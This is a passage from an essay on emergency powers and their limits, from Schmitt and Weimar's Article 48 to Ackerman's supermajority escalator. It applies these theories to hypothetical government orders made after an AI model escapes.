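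A narrower halt might pass. Suppose the developer is days from finishing a second model with the same security flaw that let the first one out. The government could freeze that training run for two weeks while engineers find and fix the flaw. The order would have a specific reason and a foreseeable end. If officials also wanted to stop everyone else's training, they would have time to ask the legislature for a law.

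## The state-of-exception critique: why limits may not hold

Rossiter's criteria only help if someone can enforce them against the person who holds the emergency power. Several theorists of the state of exception doubt that anyone can. In a state of exception, a government suspends the normal legal order in the name of saving it. Some of these theorists think no legal limit could hold in a real emergency. Others claim only that limits have often failed.

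### Schmitt and the power to decide

The stronger claim comes from Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer who became a Nazi. He had not supported the party before Hitler took office, but from 1933 he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his position in 1936, after rivals attacked him as a careerist, and was unrepentant after the war. Some scholars put his conduct down to ambition, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, there is a strong case that his antisemitism and hostility to liberal law disposed him to support the regime.

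Carl Schmitt's main works on emergencies are from 1921 and 1922. The first, *Dictatorship*, distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator holds a limited commission to defend an existing constitution, as the Roman dictators did. A sovereign dictator sets the existing constitution aside to create a new one, claiming to act in the name of the people. Schmitt's example of the second kind was the governments of the French Revolution.

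Nobody can formally authorise a sovereign dictator or bind one with an expiry date, because the old constitution no longer applies and the new one is not yet in force. Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship is entirely commissarial. But a ruler can begin as one kind of dictator and turn into the other, and the first few decrees may look the same either way.

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that officials who keep applying them in chaos will get haphazard results and may block the action that would end the emergency. Because nobody can foresee what the next emergency will be or what it will take to end it, the law can specify at most who decides, not what they should decide. Schmitt thought even that was optional, because anyone who can in fact suspend the law and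 restore order by force is sovereign, whatever the constitution provides.

The critique goes too far, because although a legislature cannot list every future emergency, many useful limits don't depend on what the emergency is. A rule that a shutdown order lapses after seven days requires no forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that many democracies today may have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order.

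Schmitt's theory is more useful as a warning about obedience. A leader can suspend the law only with enough support, so the limits on emergency power depend on whether soldiers, officials and judges obey a leader who ignores those limits. Both sides of this argument often cite the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 applied when public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered". The president could then take whatever measures were necessary to restore them, with the army's help if needed. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights, which covered personal liberty, the home, private communications, free expression, assembly, association and property.

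*The Weimar Constitution* (1919), as translated in German History in Documents and Images, contained checks on the president's emergency powers. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, of his measures without delay, and it could annul them. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree. A further clause left the details to a future statute.

All of these checks depended on how the president used his own powers. He appointed and dismissed the chancellor. He could also fend off a demand to lift his emergency measures by dissolving the Reichstag, as the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* explains. The promised statute was never passed, partly because President Hindenburg resisted any limit on his authority (Raithel and Strenge 2000, *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*). The courts could have provided an outside check, but Johnson notes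 that they consistently refused to examine whether a measure was necessary.

Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until 1925, used Article 48 heavily. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, when the republic faced armed revolts from left and right and the collapse of its currency. Ebert's government could act only where the army would obey. Troops readily put down communist risings, but when right-wing rebels took Berlin in March 1920, the soldiers there sympathised with them and the government could do little. The text of Article 48 was the same in both cases, which fits Schmitt's point about factual power.

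From 1924 to 1929 the presidents hardly used Article 48 except to revoke older decrees. In July 1930, during the Depression, the Reichstag voted down Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's finance bill, and Hindenburg issued it as an emergency decree. The Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221, as Article 48 allowed, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day. The election in September greatly increased the number of Nazi deputies.

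Deputies now knew that annulling a decree could cost them another election. The new Reichstag rejected motions to revoke emergency decrees, in one roll call by 292 votes to 254, according to the parliamentary record in the Reichstagsprotokolle. Johnson quotes the historian Eberhard Kolb's figures for what followed:

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
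| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 66 |

The decrees were partly a result of the Reichstag's paralysis, but they also contributed to it. Parties had less reason to compromise when the president would govern anyway and take the blame for unpopular measures.

### The decree of February 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On the evening of 27 February the Reichstag building burned, and the Nazis blamed a communist conspiracy. Around midday on the 28th the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, presented a draft decree to the cabinet, and Hindenburg signed it that day.

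Frick could work so fast because he had models to copy. He told the cabinet that he had based the draft on a July 1932 decree that imposed military rule on the Berlin area. Raithel and Strenge trace the clause suspending basic rights further back, to a template that the justice ministry wrote in 1919 and Ebert's governments used repeatedly. The Nazis thus began their dictatorship with wording that democrats had drafted, and its familiarity made the step look legal.

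The *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (1933), as published by German History in Documents and Images, suspended all seven rights "until further notice". It also let the national government take over a state's powers if the government judged that the state had failed to restore order. UPI's *Germany gets martial law, constitutional safeguards suspended* (1933), written that night, said the restrictions would last "until Communism no longer is a menace".

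The police arrested thousands of communists and Social Democrats. Officials soon used the decree, which was aimed at communists, against church groups and even opponents of vaccination. The suspension of basic rights lasted until the regime fell in 1945. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. It was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different cabinet took office, but by 1937 nobody was in a position to enforce either condition.

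"Until further notice" also appears in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The phrase alone is a poor predictor of whether a measure will be lifted, since most of Ebert's decrees used it and his governments did lift them. By 1933, a different government would decide when to lift such decrees.

Weimar is strong evidence against Article 48 but weaker evidence against emergency clauses in general. Article 48 let the president both declare the emergency and control the resulting powers, which violates Rossiter's second criterion. He needed no approving vote and faced no deadline. Nazis and Communists also held 319 of the 608 Reichstag seats after the July 1932 election, and any device that relies on a legislature will work poorly when most legislators want to abolish the constitution.

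Schmitt took sides during the republic's last years, arguing that the president, rather than a court, should be the guardian of the constitution. Raithel and Strenge name him as the leading thinker behind a school of lawyers who came to treat a general state emergency as sufficient authority, even without Article 48. Limits on emergency power are more likely to fail when lawyers teach the people meant to enforce them that such limits cannot hold.

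### Agamben: the exception as normal government

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben adopts much of Schmitt's theory but is alarmed by its consequences. In *State of Exception* (2005), he argues that the exception increasingly tends to become "the dominant paradigm of government", in democracies as well as dictatorships. Because the Nazis never revoked the February decree, he describes the Third Reich as a twelve-year state of exception.

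Schmitt defended the state of exception as a way to restore normal conditions so that the law could apply again. Agamben replies that an exception that never ends cannot restore those conditions, so Schmitt's defence fails. Agamben takes this point from the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote that for the oppressed the state of exception is the rule.

Agamben bases his explanation on the phrase "force of law". In an emergency, a decree can have the force of a statute without being one. Executives that get used to this keep governing by decree and let parliament approve the results afterwards, which Agamben considers routine in today's democracies. He adds that a government can create a state of exception without formally declaring it. If that is right, devices that take effect only after a declaration will miss many of the cases that matter.

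Agamben's main contemporary example is President Bush's military order of 13 November 2001. The Patriot Act, passed a few weeks earlier, let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but required the government to deport or charge them within seven days. Bush's order authorized indefinite detention and military tribunals. Agamben argues that the men held at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime under American law, so no body of law defined their status.

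The example is powerful, but it doesn't support a claim about government in general, because most decrees do not put anyone beyond the reach of the law. Agamben says little about how to distinguish an ordinary regulation made in a hurry from a first step toward something like Guantánamo, and an account of emergency powers needs to make that distinction.

The online encyclopedia entry *Giorgio Agamben* records that Agamben criticised Italy's COVID-19 lockdowns, mask requirements and vaccination passes as an expanded state of exception. He was right that a democracy had confined people to their homes remarkably quickly, and that it was worth asking who would end the restrictions. But Italy's government ended its pandemic state of emergency on 31 March 2022. A mask rule that officials publish, dispute and later withdraw differs a good deal from detention without charge. A theory that puts both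 in the same category gives little guidance to a legislature trying to allow such mask rules and forbid such detention.

### Scheppele's emergency script

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist of law at Princeton, draws a pessimistic conclusion from case studies. *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* (Scheppele, 2023) uses reports that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s. The commission asked its experts to record what each government did and what legal authority it cited.

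She found very little lawlessness. Emergencies produce huge quantities of law, because a leader who wants a state to change course quickly has to give it new instructions, and these are usually laws. Emergencies also seldom have a clear beginning or end. These findings contradict Schmitt and Agamben, who both treat the exception as a suspension of law, but they give no reason to expect that legality will restrain the executive.

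Most of the emergencies followed a sequence that Scheppele calls the emergency script. Power first moves to the executive, often because parliament is already weak or has handed over standby powers by ordinary statute. The army takes on civilian work such as detaining suspects. Summary procedures replace slower ones, and auditors, inspectors and courts become less able to check the executive. The government then detains some people before they have done anything and bans others from gathering.

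Next, the government criminalizes speech that used to be legal and forces people to disclose things they could once keep private. It hides more of its own actions while increasing its surveillance of citizens. In the later stages, officials use violence against enemies because they expect an attack, whether or not one is coming.

The last step in the critique is that emergency powers outlast the emergencies they were created for. India authorised special powers for an emergency in 1965 and used them for a very different one in 1975. Greece wrote emergency laws for 1946 to 1950, and its rulers used them again in 1967, although the laws were inconsistent with the constitution adopted in between. In 1962 the Colombian parliament made permanent every temporary emergency decree issued from 1949 to 1958.

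This script is the most useful part of the critique because it describes things an observer can look for. But the commission that chose the cases was investigating what emergencies do to human rights and had every reason to choose bad ones, so the script shows how emergencies go wrong but not how often. Scheppele also proposes defining an emergency as the form of government that follows the script. Under that definition, a short emergency without abuses would not be evidence against her account.

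Johnson cites her earlier argument about "small emergencies", problems that seem to justify exceptional measures but not a rethink of the constitution. She thinks the United States has lived with these almost continuously since the First World War, and that each one leaves the presidency a little stronger. The June 2026 order, issued without an emergency declaration, may well be an example.

### Two replies

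The political theorist Nomi Lazar rejects a sharp divide between normal times and emergencies. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), she argues that the same values apply in both. Liberal states also limit liberty for the sake of order and safety in normal times, as when a health officer quarantines a patient. In an emergency, order and safety carry more weight because the danger is greater, but liberty still counts. Officials therefore remain accountable for what they do, by standards that people already understand.

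Lazar's reply undercuts the premise of Schmitt's argument. If an emergency differs from normal life only in degree, nobody needs a power to step outside the law, and it makes sense to ask whether each measure was proportionate. The reply is less effective against Scheppele, who also sees continuity between emergencies and ordinary law but worries that this continuity makes emergency powers easier to keep.

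The other reply is that many emergencies did end, including several in Weimar. Limits on emergency power held there in 1923 and 1924, under the same constitution that failed in 1933. Ebert put the whole country under military emergency rule in September 1923, and the government lifted it at the end of February 1924. In October 1923 the Reichstag passed an act letting the cabinet rule by decree on economic matters. The act was to lapse by 31 March 1924, or earlier if the parties in government changed. It lapsed in November 1923, when the Social Democrats left the government.

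Emergencies did not always end completely. When Germany's military emergency ended in February 1924, the interior minister received special powers against enemies of the constitution for another eight months. The military emergency in Berlin in July 1932 lasted less than a week, but its purpose was to protect Chancellor Franz von Papen's removal of the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. That government never recovered its power. The length of an emergency may therefore not show its purpose. Later governments in France and the United States also ended emergencies after making some of the emergency measures permanent law.

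These endings show that limits can hold, but not that they hold against a leader determined to break them, because in 1923 and 1924 the people in charge wanted the republic to survive. Rossiter wanted someone other than the holder of the power to end the emergency. Given what happened in Weimar, that must also be a person or body the executive cannot dismiss, dissolve or wait out.

### What the critique predicts for the test orders

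If the critique is right, the government will act within hours to shut down the machines running the escaped model (Order A), whether or not a statute clearly allows it, and lawyers will find a legal basis later. The use of export law in June 2026 gives this prediction some support.

The shutdown itself would probably end, since keeping harmless machines off serves no purpose. Scheppele's script suggests watching the legal authority instead, which a later government might use against a different target. A short expiry date would have an advantage that Article 48 lacked, because private cloud companies would carry out the order and could turn the machines back on without permission once it lapsed. Officials could still pressure the companies informally, as the aftermath of the June order shows.

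The critique seems most likely to be right about Order B, the inspection of cloud providers. Officials would be reading private records while having good reasons to keep their own findings secret, so Scheppele's reversal of transparency would follow without anyone intending it. If the critique is right, officials will also use data collected to find a runaway model for other purposes, such as tax or immigration cases. A legislature could test this by requiring a public list of every way officials use the records.

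Agamben's thesis applies most directly to Order C, the halt to all large training runs. The halt has no natural end, so he would expect it to turn into a permanent licensing system that officials run by decree, with no single day on which the emergency became normal government. Some writers go further and argue that AI could make emergency government permanent.

The Weimar Republic also provides an example of replacing emergency decrees with legislation. After right-wing extremists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, Ebert issued decrees to protect the republic. His government expected to need the measures for years, so within a month it took them to the Reichstag, which passed them as a statute with a time limit.

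## The case for trusting the executive and relying on politics

Agamben and Scheppele are alarmed that legal limits are weak. Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, agree that the limits are weak but think a democracy can manage without them. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) argues that governments should have wide latitude in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess their security policy. *The Executive Unbound* (2011) goes further, arguing that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world and that nothing needs to be done about it. Posner and Vermeule think elections, public opinion and the president's need to be believed provide most of the restraint that lawyers expect from statutes and courts.

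### Why the executive leads in a crisis

Posner and Vermeule's case rests partly on a dilemma for legislatures, which they set out in detail in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). Before a crisis, nobody knows who would gain or lose from an emergency law, which makes it easier to write a fair one but gives no party much reason to fight for it. Once the crisis has begun, a large assembly with two chambers and many committees is too slow to manage it.

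Congress sometimes passes framework statutes when public anger at a president is high. It passed several after Watergate, including the National Emergencies Act. But new presidents take office, the coalitions behind the statutes break up, and Congress loses the will to enforce them.

The executive therefore acts first, under whatever old statute it can find. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed emergency loans. The rescue was formally a loan, but a government trust ended up with 79.9% of the company's stock. Lutnick's use of export law to take two AI models offline fits this pattern.

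Courts act even later, because someone has to sue first. By the time judges rule, the measure has usually worked or failed. Judges also know less than the officials they review and don't want to be blamed for blocking an emergency response. Posner and Vermeule note that the Supreme Court ruled against the Bush administration over Guantánamo detainees in 2006 and 2008, but even then did not order anyone's release.

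### The evidence from 2001 and 2008

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked Congress for open-ended authority to use force against terrorism. Within days Congress limited that authority to those connected with the attacks. House Republicans worried about civil liberties then forced the administration to accept narrower powers and an expiry provision in the Patriot Act.

In September 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with the purchases exempt from court review. The House rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. Four days later the House passed another version. It added some court review and oversight bodies without coercive power, but it also let the Treasury buy shares in struggling firms, which Paulson had not requested. The Treasury soon dropped its plan to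 buy the mortgage assets and bought bank shares instead. It also used the money to rescue carmakers, although the White House had failed to get a bill for that purpose through Congress.

Posner and Vermeule summarise the pattern by saying that the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. They also say what would have proved them wrong, such as Congress rejecting the bailout altogether or managing the purchases through its own committees.

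A difference between the two crises also supports Posner and Vermeule's trust in politics. After 2001 the Bush administration claimed constitutional power to override statutes, but in 2008 it made no such claim and went to Congress. Posner and Vermeule considered whether differences in the law, the danger or public fear could explain this, and found none sufficient. They give more weight to the president's loss of popularity and credibility after setbacks in Iraq, the Abu Ghraib prison scandal and the mishandling of Hurricane Katrina. The bailout also divided the public over who would benefit. Their account is plausible, but it compares only two crises under one president.

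*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of their 2011 book, opens with a scene from 2008 that suggests the opposite. Paulson and the head of the Federal Reserve had just told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limit of its legal authority. Paulson then went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded for legislation. It is hard to see why he would do that if law and Congress placed no real limits on him.

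Posner and Vermeule answer that the Fed could probably have bought the assets without a new statute, but that congressional support was still valuable because it showed the policy would survive a change of government. This is a substantial concession, because if a president needs a vote in Congress before anyone will believe his promises, Congress constrains him, whether or not a court would.

### The security-liberty frontier

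*Terror in the Balance* rests on a model that plots every policy the government could choose on a graph, with security on one axis and liberty on the other. The best available combinations form a frontier. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, explains that if a policy is below the frontier, the government can change it to get more of both, but if it is on the frontier, getting more of one means giving up some of the other.

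Suppose inspectors looking for an escaped AI model read every customer's files at a cloud company, although the model could run only on a few thousand machines with advanced chips. That policy is below the frontier, because searching only those machines would be faster and protect more people's privacy. Once the inspectors have narrowed the search as far as they can, any further gain in privacy means a greater chance of missing a copy.

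An emergency makes extra security more valuable, so a sensible government moves along the frontier towards security and moves back as the danger fades. The model does not specify who should choose the point on the frontier. Posner and Vermeule would give that choice to the executive because it has better information and can act faster.

### Their doubts about ratchets and dictators

Many people fear that emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never fully shrinking back. Posner and Vermeule discuss this theory sceptically in a chapter of their 2007 book. In a later article, they offer a simpler explanation, that some measures survive because officials and the public think they work. Restoring the old rules might also bring back the conditions that made the measures necessary.

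This explains why airlines have kept the reinforced cockpit doors they fitted after 2001. It fits Scheppele's examples from Colombia and Greece less well. The explanation works best when people can tell whether a measure is helping.

In *Tyrannophobia*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) argue that Americans' fear of dictatorship is irrational and gets in the way of useful reforms. The United States has never had a dictator or been likely to get one. They find it implausible that the fear itself has kept dictators away, and think other explanations have better evidence. In *Tyrannophobia in the Age of Trump*, Posner later wrote that it was time to return to the paper.

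National wealth may help protect democracies. Vermeule cites research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators, who found that no democracy had slid into authoritarianism once average income exceeded about $6,000 in 1995 dollars. Weimar Germany was below that level, and the United States is far above it.

The finding is less reassuring than it was in 2011. Turkey was above the threshold by most measures when Erdogan used the 2016 emergency to expand the powers of his office. Past leaders also needed many officials to cooperate, and AI might reduce that need.

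### Why professionals follow rules under pressure

The law professor Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), attacks the assumption that a faster response needs fewer rules. He describes two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They spent precious time on this because people under pressure make mistakes, and the wrong blood could have killed her. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

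He thinks advocates of executive discretion confuse urgency with novelty. An urgent threat may be familiar, in which case a trained team does best by following a drill. A new threat may last for decades, which leaves time to consult people and revise the plan. People can't write detailed instructions for a danger they don't yet understand, but they can require a second opinion before any major decision.

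Hospital rules come from long experience, and nobody has comparable experience of escaped AI models. Doctors and nurses also developed many of these rules themselves, so the example supports training and checklists more directly than it supports review by judges. Posner and Vermeule could accept every checklist that Holmes recommends, because in their terms a policy that a checklist would improve is below the frontier.

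The main disagreement is over how often governments choose bad policies and whether outsiders can help correct them. Posner and Vermeule argue that judges know less than security officials and have the same biases. Holmes replies that this is the wrong comparison, because an executive that makes better decisions than a court would may make even better decisions when it has to explain them to a court.

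His best example is Guantánamo. The United States paid bounties for captured "terrorists" in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which gave people a reason to turn in the wrong men. It then held hundreds of detainees without even brief individual hearings, and interrogators spent time on people who knew little or nothing. Hearings would have improved both liberty and security by freeing some innocent men and letting the interrogators concentrate on the others.

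### What voters need to see

Political restraint depends on the public finding out what the government did. The Abu Ghraib scandal damaged Bush because people saw the photographs. Voters could not punish him for his warrantless surveillance programme in the 2004 election, because the press did not reveal it until December 2005.

Posner and Vermeule's own account makes this problem worse. They write that in both 2001 and 2008 only experts, perhaps only those with security clearances, could really understand the threat, and that the experts disagreed and could not explain it adequately to the public. A public in that position may notice a disaster, but it will struggle to tell a necessary measure from an excessive one.

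Holmes accepts that governments need some secrets, but he would not let officials whose reputations are at stake choose what to conceal, since they can use secrecy to hide their mistakes. He adds that officials who hide a decision from Congress and the press often hide it from other agencies too, including experts who might have found its flaws. Secrecy seems the most serious weakness in the case for relying on politics, because the executive controls much of the information voters need to restrain it.

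### Sweeping measures with broad support

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, also want to give governments more room, but would keep the courts involved. Traditional doctrine allows emergency measures only if they are necessary, proportionate and meant to restore the situation before the crisis. In *Emergency Powers for Good* (2024), Chachko and Linos would sometimes allow measures that change society permanently, such as the European Union's huge stimulus programme after COVID-19. They would still require a severe crisis, a transparent procedure and a time limit, but would replace necessity and proportionality with two conditions, both of which a measure must meet.

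The first is broad consensus, which Chachko and Linos define in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* as "genuine cross-ideological agreement across political institutions and party lines". The second is a stronger rule against discrimination. It bans open discrimination by race, religion or nationality, and requires "careful consideration of how emergency measures might affect vulnerable groups, even indirectly". A measure that disproportionately burdens marginalised communities fails this second requirement even if it has broad political support.

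They apply the test to three American cases. President Trump's border wall fails because Congress twice voted against it, and it may also fail the discrimination rule because of its effect on border communities. President Biden's student debt relief fails because nobody in the opposing party supported it. The 2008 rescue of the carmakers passes because President Bush, President-elect Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress all backed it.

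Chachko and Linos acknowledge serious doubts about whether Congress had authorised that rescue. Critics at the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity object in Notice & Comment that consensus does not justify abusing emergency powers. Chachko and Linos reply that their test would supplement existing legal limits, and that agreement between the parties is only a reason to lean towards upholding a measure.

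Fear can also produce agreement that does not last. The scheme relies on the discrimination rule and the time limit to guard against this, and it is restricted to stable democracies with strong courts. The discrimination rule is important because it would clearly have ruled out the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, which was popular.

### Applying the argument to the test orders

Posner and Vermeule's approach suits Order A, the shutdown of the machines running the escaped model. Officials would act within hours, and if they shut down the wrong machines, angry customers would publicize the mistake. Holmes would add a drill, such as having a government official read out the list of machines while an engineer at the cloud company checks it against the company's records. Chachko and Linos would apply the traditional test of necessity and proportionality, because the order aims only to restore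 normal conditions.

Politics is a much weaker check on Order B, the inspection of cloud providers. Customers may never learn that officials have read their records, so they cannot complain or vote accordingly. That strengthens the case for letting someone outside the agency decide on each extension.

Order C, the halt to all large training runs, would change an industry rather than restore it, so it is the kind of measure Chachko and Linos have in mind. It would need a time limit and support from both parties. The direct burden would fall on a few rich companies, but a court would also have to consider indirect effects, such as job losses in a remote town that relied on a data centre.

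Those companies could make the costs of the halt very visible, but the public would find it much harder to judge the danger that justified it. In 2008 anyone could watch share prices fall, but the evidence about a new model's abilities may exist only in a developer's internal tests and classified government ones. The developer has a reason to understate the danger, and officials who have ordered a halt have a reason to exaggerate it. If no disaster follows, voters cannot tell whether the halt prevented one or was never needed. They could judge better if the government had to publish the test results, or show the most sensitive ones to independent experts who could report whether the results supported the halt.

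## The supermajority escalator: each renewal needs more votes

Voters struggle to judge an emergency when the executive holds most of the evidence. Bruce Ackerman would give that evidence to the opposition in the legislature, along with a veto that gets stronger the longer the emergency lasts. A supermajority is a required vote share above one half, such as 60 percent. Under Ackerman's supermajority escalator, each renewal of an emergency needs a larger majority than the last, so fewer legislators can block it.

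Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, set out the scheme in *The Emergency Constitution*. He expected more attacks like those of 11 September 2001 and feared that each would produce repressive laws that stayed in force. Most countries had written their emergency clauses for invasions and revolutions, which could bring down the state. Ackerman thought terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not replace the government of an established democracy. He worried more that the government would become too strong after an attack.

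He therefore gave emergency powers a limited purpose, which he called reassurance. The state should use them to show frightened citizens that it is acting to prevent a second attack, without doing lasting damage to their rights. The main power he had in mind was detaining suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than the criminal law requires.

### The timetable and the votes

Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack kills many civilians and there is a threat of more attacks. He rejected warnings as a trigger because security services always report serious threats, and the public cannot check secret reports.

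After an attack, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. A further two-month extension would require a 60 percent majority, the next one 70 percent, and every one after that 80 percent.

Suppose a US president declares an emergency on 1 March while Congress is sitting, and the first extension lasts two months. If the rule counts all members, including absent ones, the votes are as follows:

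| Congress must approve by | Share needed | House votes to renew | House members who can block | Senate votes to renew | Senators who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Simple majority | 218 | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May | 60% | 261 | 175 | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July | 70% | 305 | 131 | 70 | 31 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 88 | 80 | 21 |

In the first Senate vote, the vice president could break a 50–50 tie. The law would also have to limit debate in the Senate, because otherwise a filibuster could raise the number of votes needed from 51 to 60 even in that first vote.

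Both chambers must approve each renewal, so opponents need to block it in only one. From September, 88 House members could end the emergency even if every senator wanted to continue it. In the Senate, 21 members from as few as eleven states could also end it. If Congress is away at the start and the first extension lasts three months, the 80 percent vote comes after about seven and a half months instead of six.

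The threshold also has to come down again, or one long emergency would make the next one almost impossible to declare. Ackerman would lower it on the same schedule by which it rose. If the September vote failed, a new emergency would need 80 percent until 8 November, 70 percent until 8 January, 60 percent until 8 March and a simple majority after that. The gradual reduction stops a president from letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next morning with 218 votes. But declaring an emergency after a real second attack in October would take 348 votes, and the law would have to specify whether the president could still act alone for the first week.

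Ackerman did not insist on these numbers, writing in a short version for The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". He cared more that the required majority grow with each renewal.

He wanted the required majority to rise for several reasons. Repeated approval by a bare majority could make emergency rule seem normal, and long detention does much more harm than a week in custody. A president who will need the opposition's votes in July also has a reason to use the powers carefully in April. And legislators who have already voted for the emergency twice can vote against it the third time without looking weak on terrorism.

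The scheme depends on enough legislators being willing to vote against renewal. Ackerman looked at an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) scorecard of fifteen House votes in the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. It showed that 115 members had voted the way the ACLU wanted on 80 percent of the issues. That is more than the 88 needed to block a renewal at the last step, although voting for civil liberties on an ordinary bill is easier than voting to end an emergency.

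### What the opposition, the victims and the courts would get

The escalator gives the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes. A president can often persuade loyal party members to overlook a scandal, but not the opponents whose votes he needs to reach a 70 or 80 percent majority.

Ackerman would therefore give the opposition most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three of its members for chair, and the majority party would choose one of them. In the United States, "the opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency, even if that party controls Congress.

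The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees would decide what to publish and would report to the other legislators before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary. They would have good reason to expose abuses, but also some reason for restraint, because voters might blame them for helping terrorists. After the emergency ended, an inquest with an opposition chair and majority would have a year to publish its findings.

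The security services would compensate innocent detainees from their own budget. This is fair to the detainees and gives the services a financial reason to find out quickly whom they have detained by mistake. Ackerman admitted that agencies might expect Congress to cover the cost, which would weaken the incentive.

Judges would mostly leave the initial decision to the legislature and mainly enforce the vote count. If a popular president tried to continue after losing a vote, a court could point out that 75 senators had voted yes when the law required 80. It would not have to decide whether the danger was real. Few other limits on emergency power are as easy for judges to apply or for the public to understand.

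### South Africa's 60 percent rule

South Africa's constitution already has a two-step escalator. Section 37 allows a state of emergency when war, insurrection, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation. According to the text published by Acts Online, a declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and any later one needs at least 60 percent. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate.

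In South Africa's 400-member assembly, the first extension needs 201 votes and later ones need 240, so 161 members can block a later extension. Ackerman called the rule a breakthrough but saw its weakness, which is that a government needs its opponents' support only if it can't reach the threshold alone. The African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from any other party.

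The government has avoided using section 37 in two obvious test cases. When riots and looting spread in July 2021, some people called for a state of emergency. An article in Daily Maverick (2021) argued against one, calling the constitutional test "an exceptionally high threshold" that even an attempted coup might not meet if there were other ways to deal with it. The government sent in soldiers but did not declare an emergency.

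During COVID-19, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act of 2002. A minister extended it month by month for about two years without a vote in the Assembly. Solidarity (2021), a trade union, explained in a submission to parliament that only a state of emergency lets the government depart from parts of the Bill of Rights. The state of disaster therefore gave the government less legal power, but enough to order people to stay at home.

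The Democratic Alliance, then an opposition party, went to court. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered whether a state of disaster was in effect a state of emergency, and whether parliament had enough oversight. The party lost, and the Constitutional Court dismissed its further appeal in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of COGTA*.

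Neither crisis tested the 60 percent rule, so South Africa provides no evidence on whether an escalator ends emergencies. It does show that a government will use a statute with easier renewal if it has one. A country that wanted an escalator for AI emergencies would have to check its telecommunications, export and disaster laws for similar ways around it.

### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

The constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge attacked the scheme in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. The Yale Law Journal printed their article alongside a critique by David Cole, and according to its *Editor's Note* (2004), each side could revise its text in response to the other. The critics preferred to rely mainly on the courts. Ackerman answered them in *This Is Not a War* (2004).

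Tribe and Gudridge questioned the goal of reassurance, arguing that calming a public that is right to be alarmed removes the pressure on the government to fix the cause. Ackerman replied that after a surprise attack nobody knows how likely another one is, so there is no correct level of alarm to aim for, and politicians can exploit the panic. His reply is convincing for the first few weeks but becomes less so as investigators learn more, and they may learn that people were not worried enough.

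Tribe and Gudridge also argued that the renewal votes could become a "fairly empty political exercise". They cited Cass Sunstein's research on group decisions to suggest that the dominant view might overwhelm the doubters. Ackerman replied that Sunstein had studied juries, whose members are new to the job and shut in a room together, whereas legislators spend their careers listening to competing interests.

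His better answer was that the emergency ends if Congress does nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues even if Congress ignores its duty to review it. The escalator instead requires the president to demand a vote and win it. Legislators would also hear from angry constituents who had been detained or kept under curfew.

Another objection was that no statute can keep emergency rules separate from normal life. Tribe and Gudridge pointed out that ordinary American life had already become more restrictive since 2001. Ackerman answered that this had happened without his statute, so it was not evidence against the statute. He worried more that presidents would bypass the scheme. If other laws already gave them equally strong powers, they would never ask for an emergency, so he wanted Congress to cut those powers back at the same time. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic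 illustrates the problem, because an official who can use export law to take two AI models offline does not need 218 votes.

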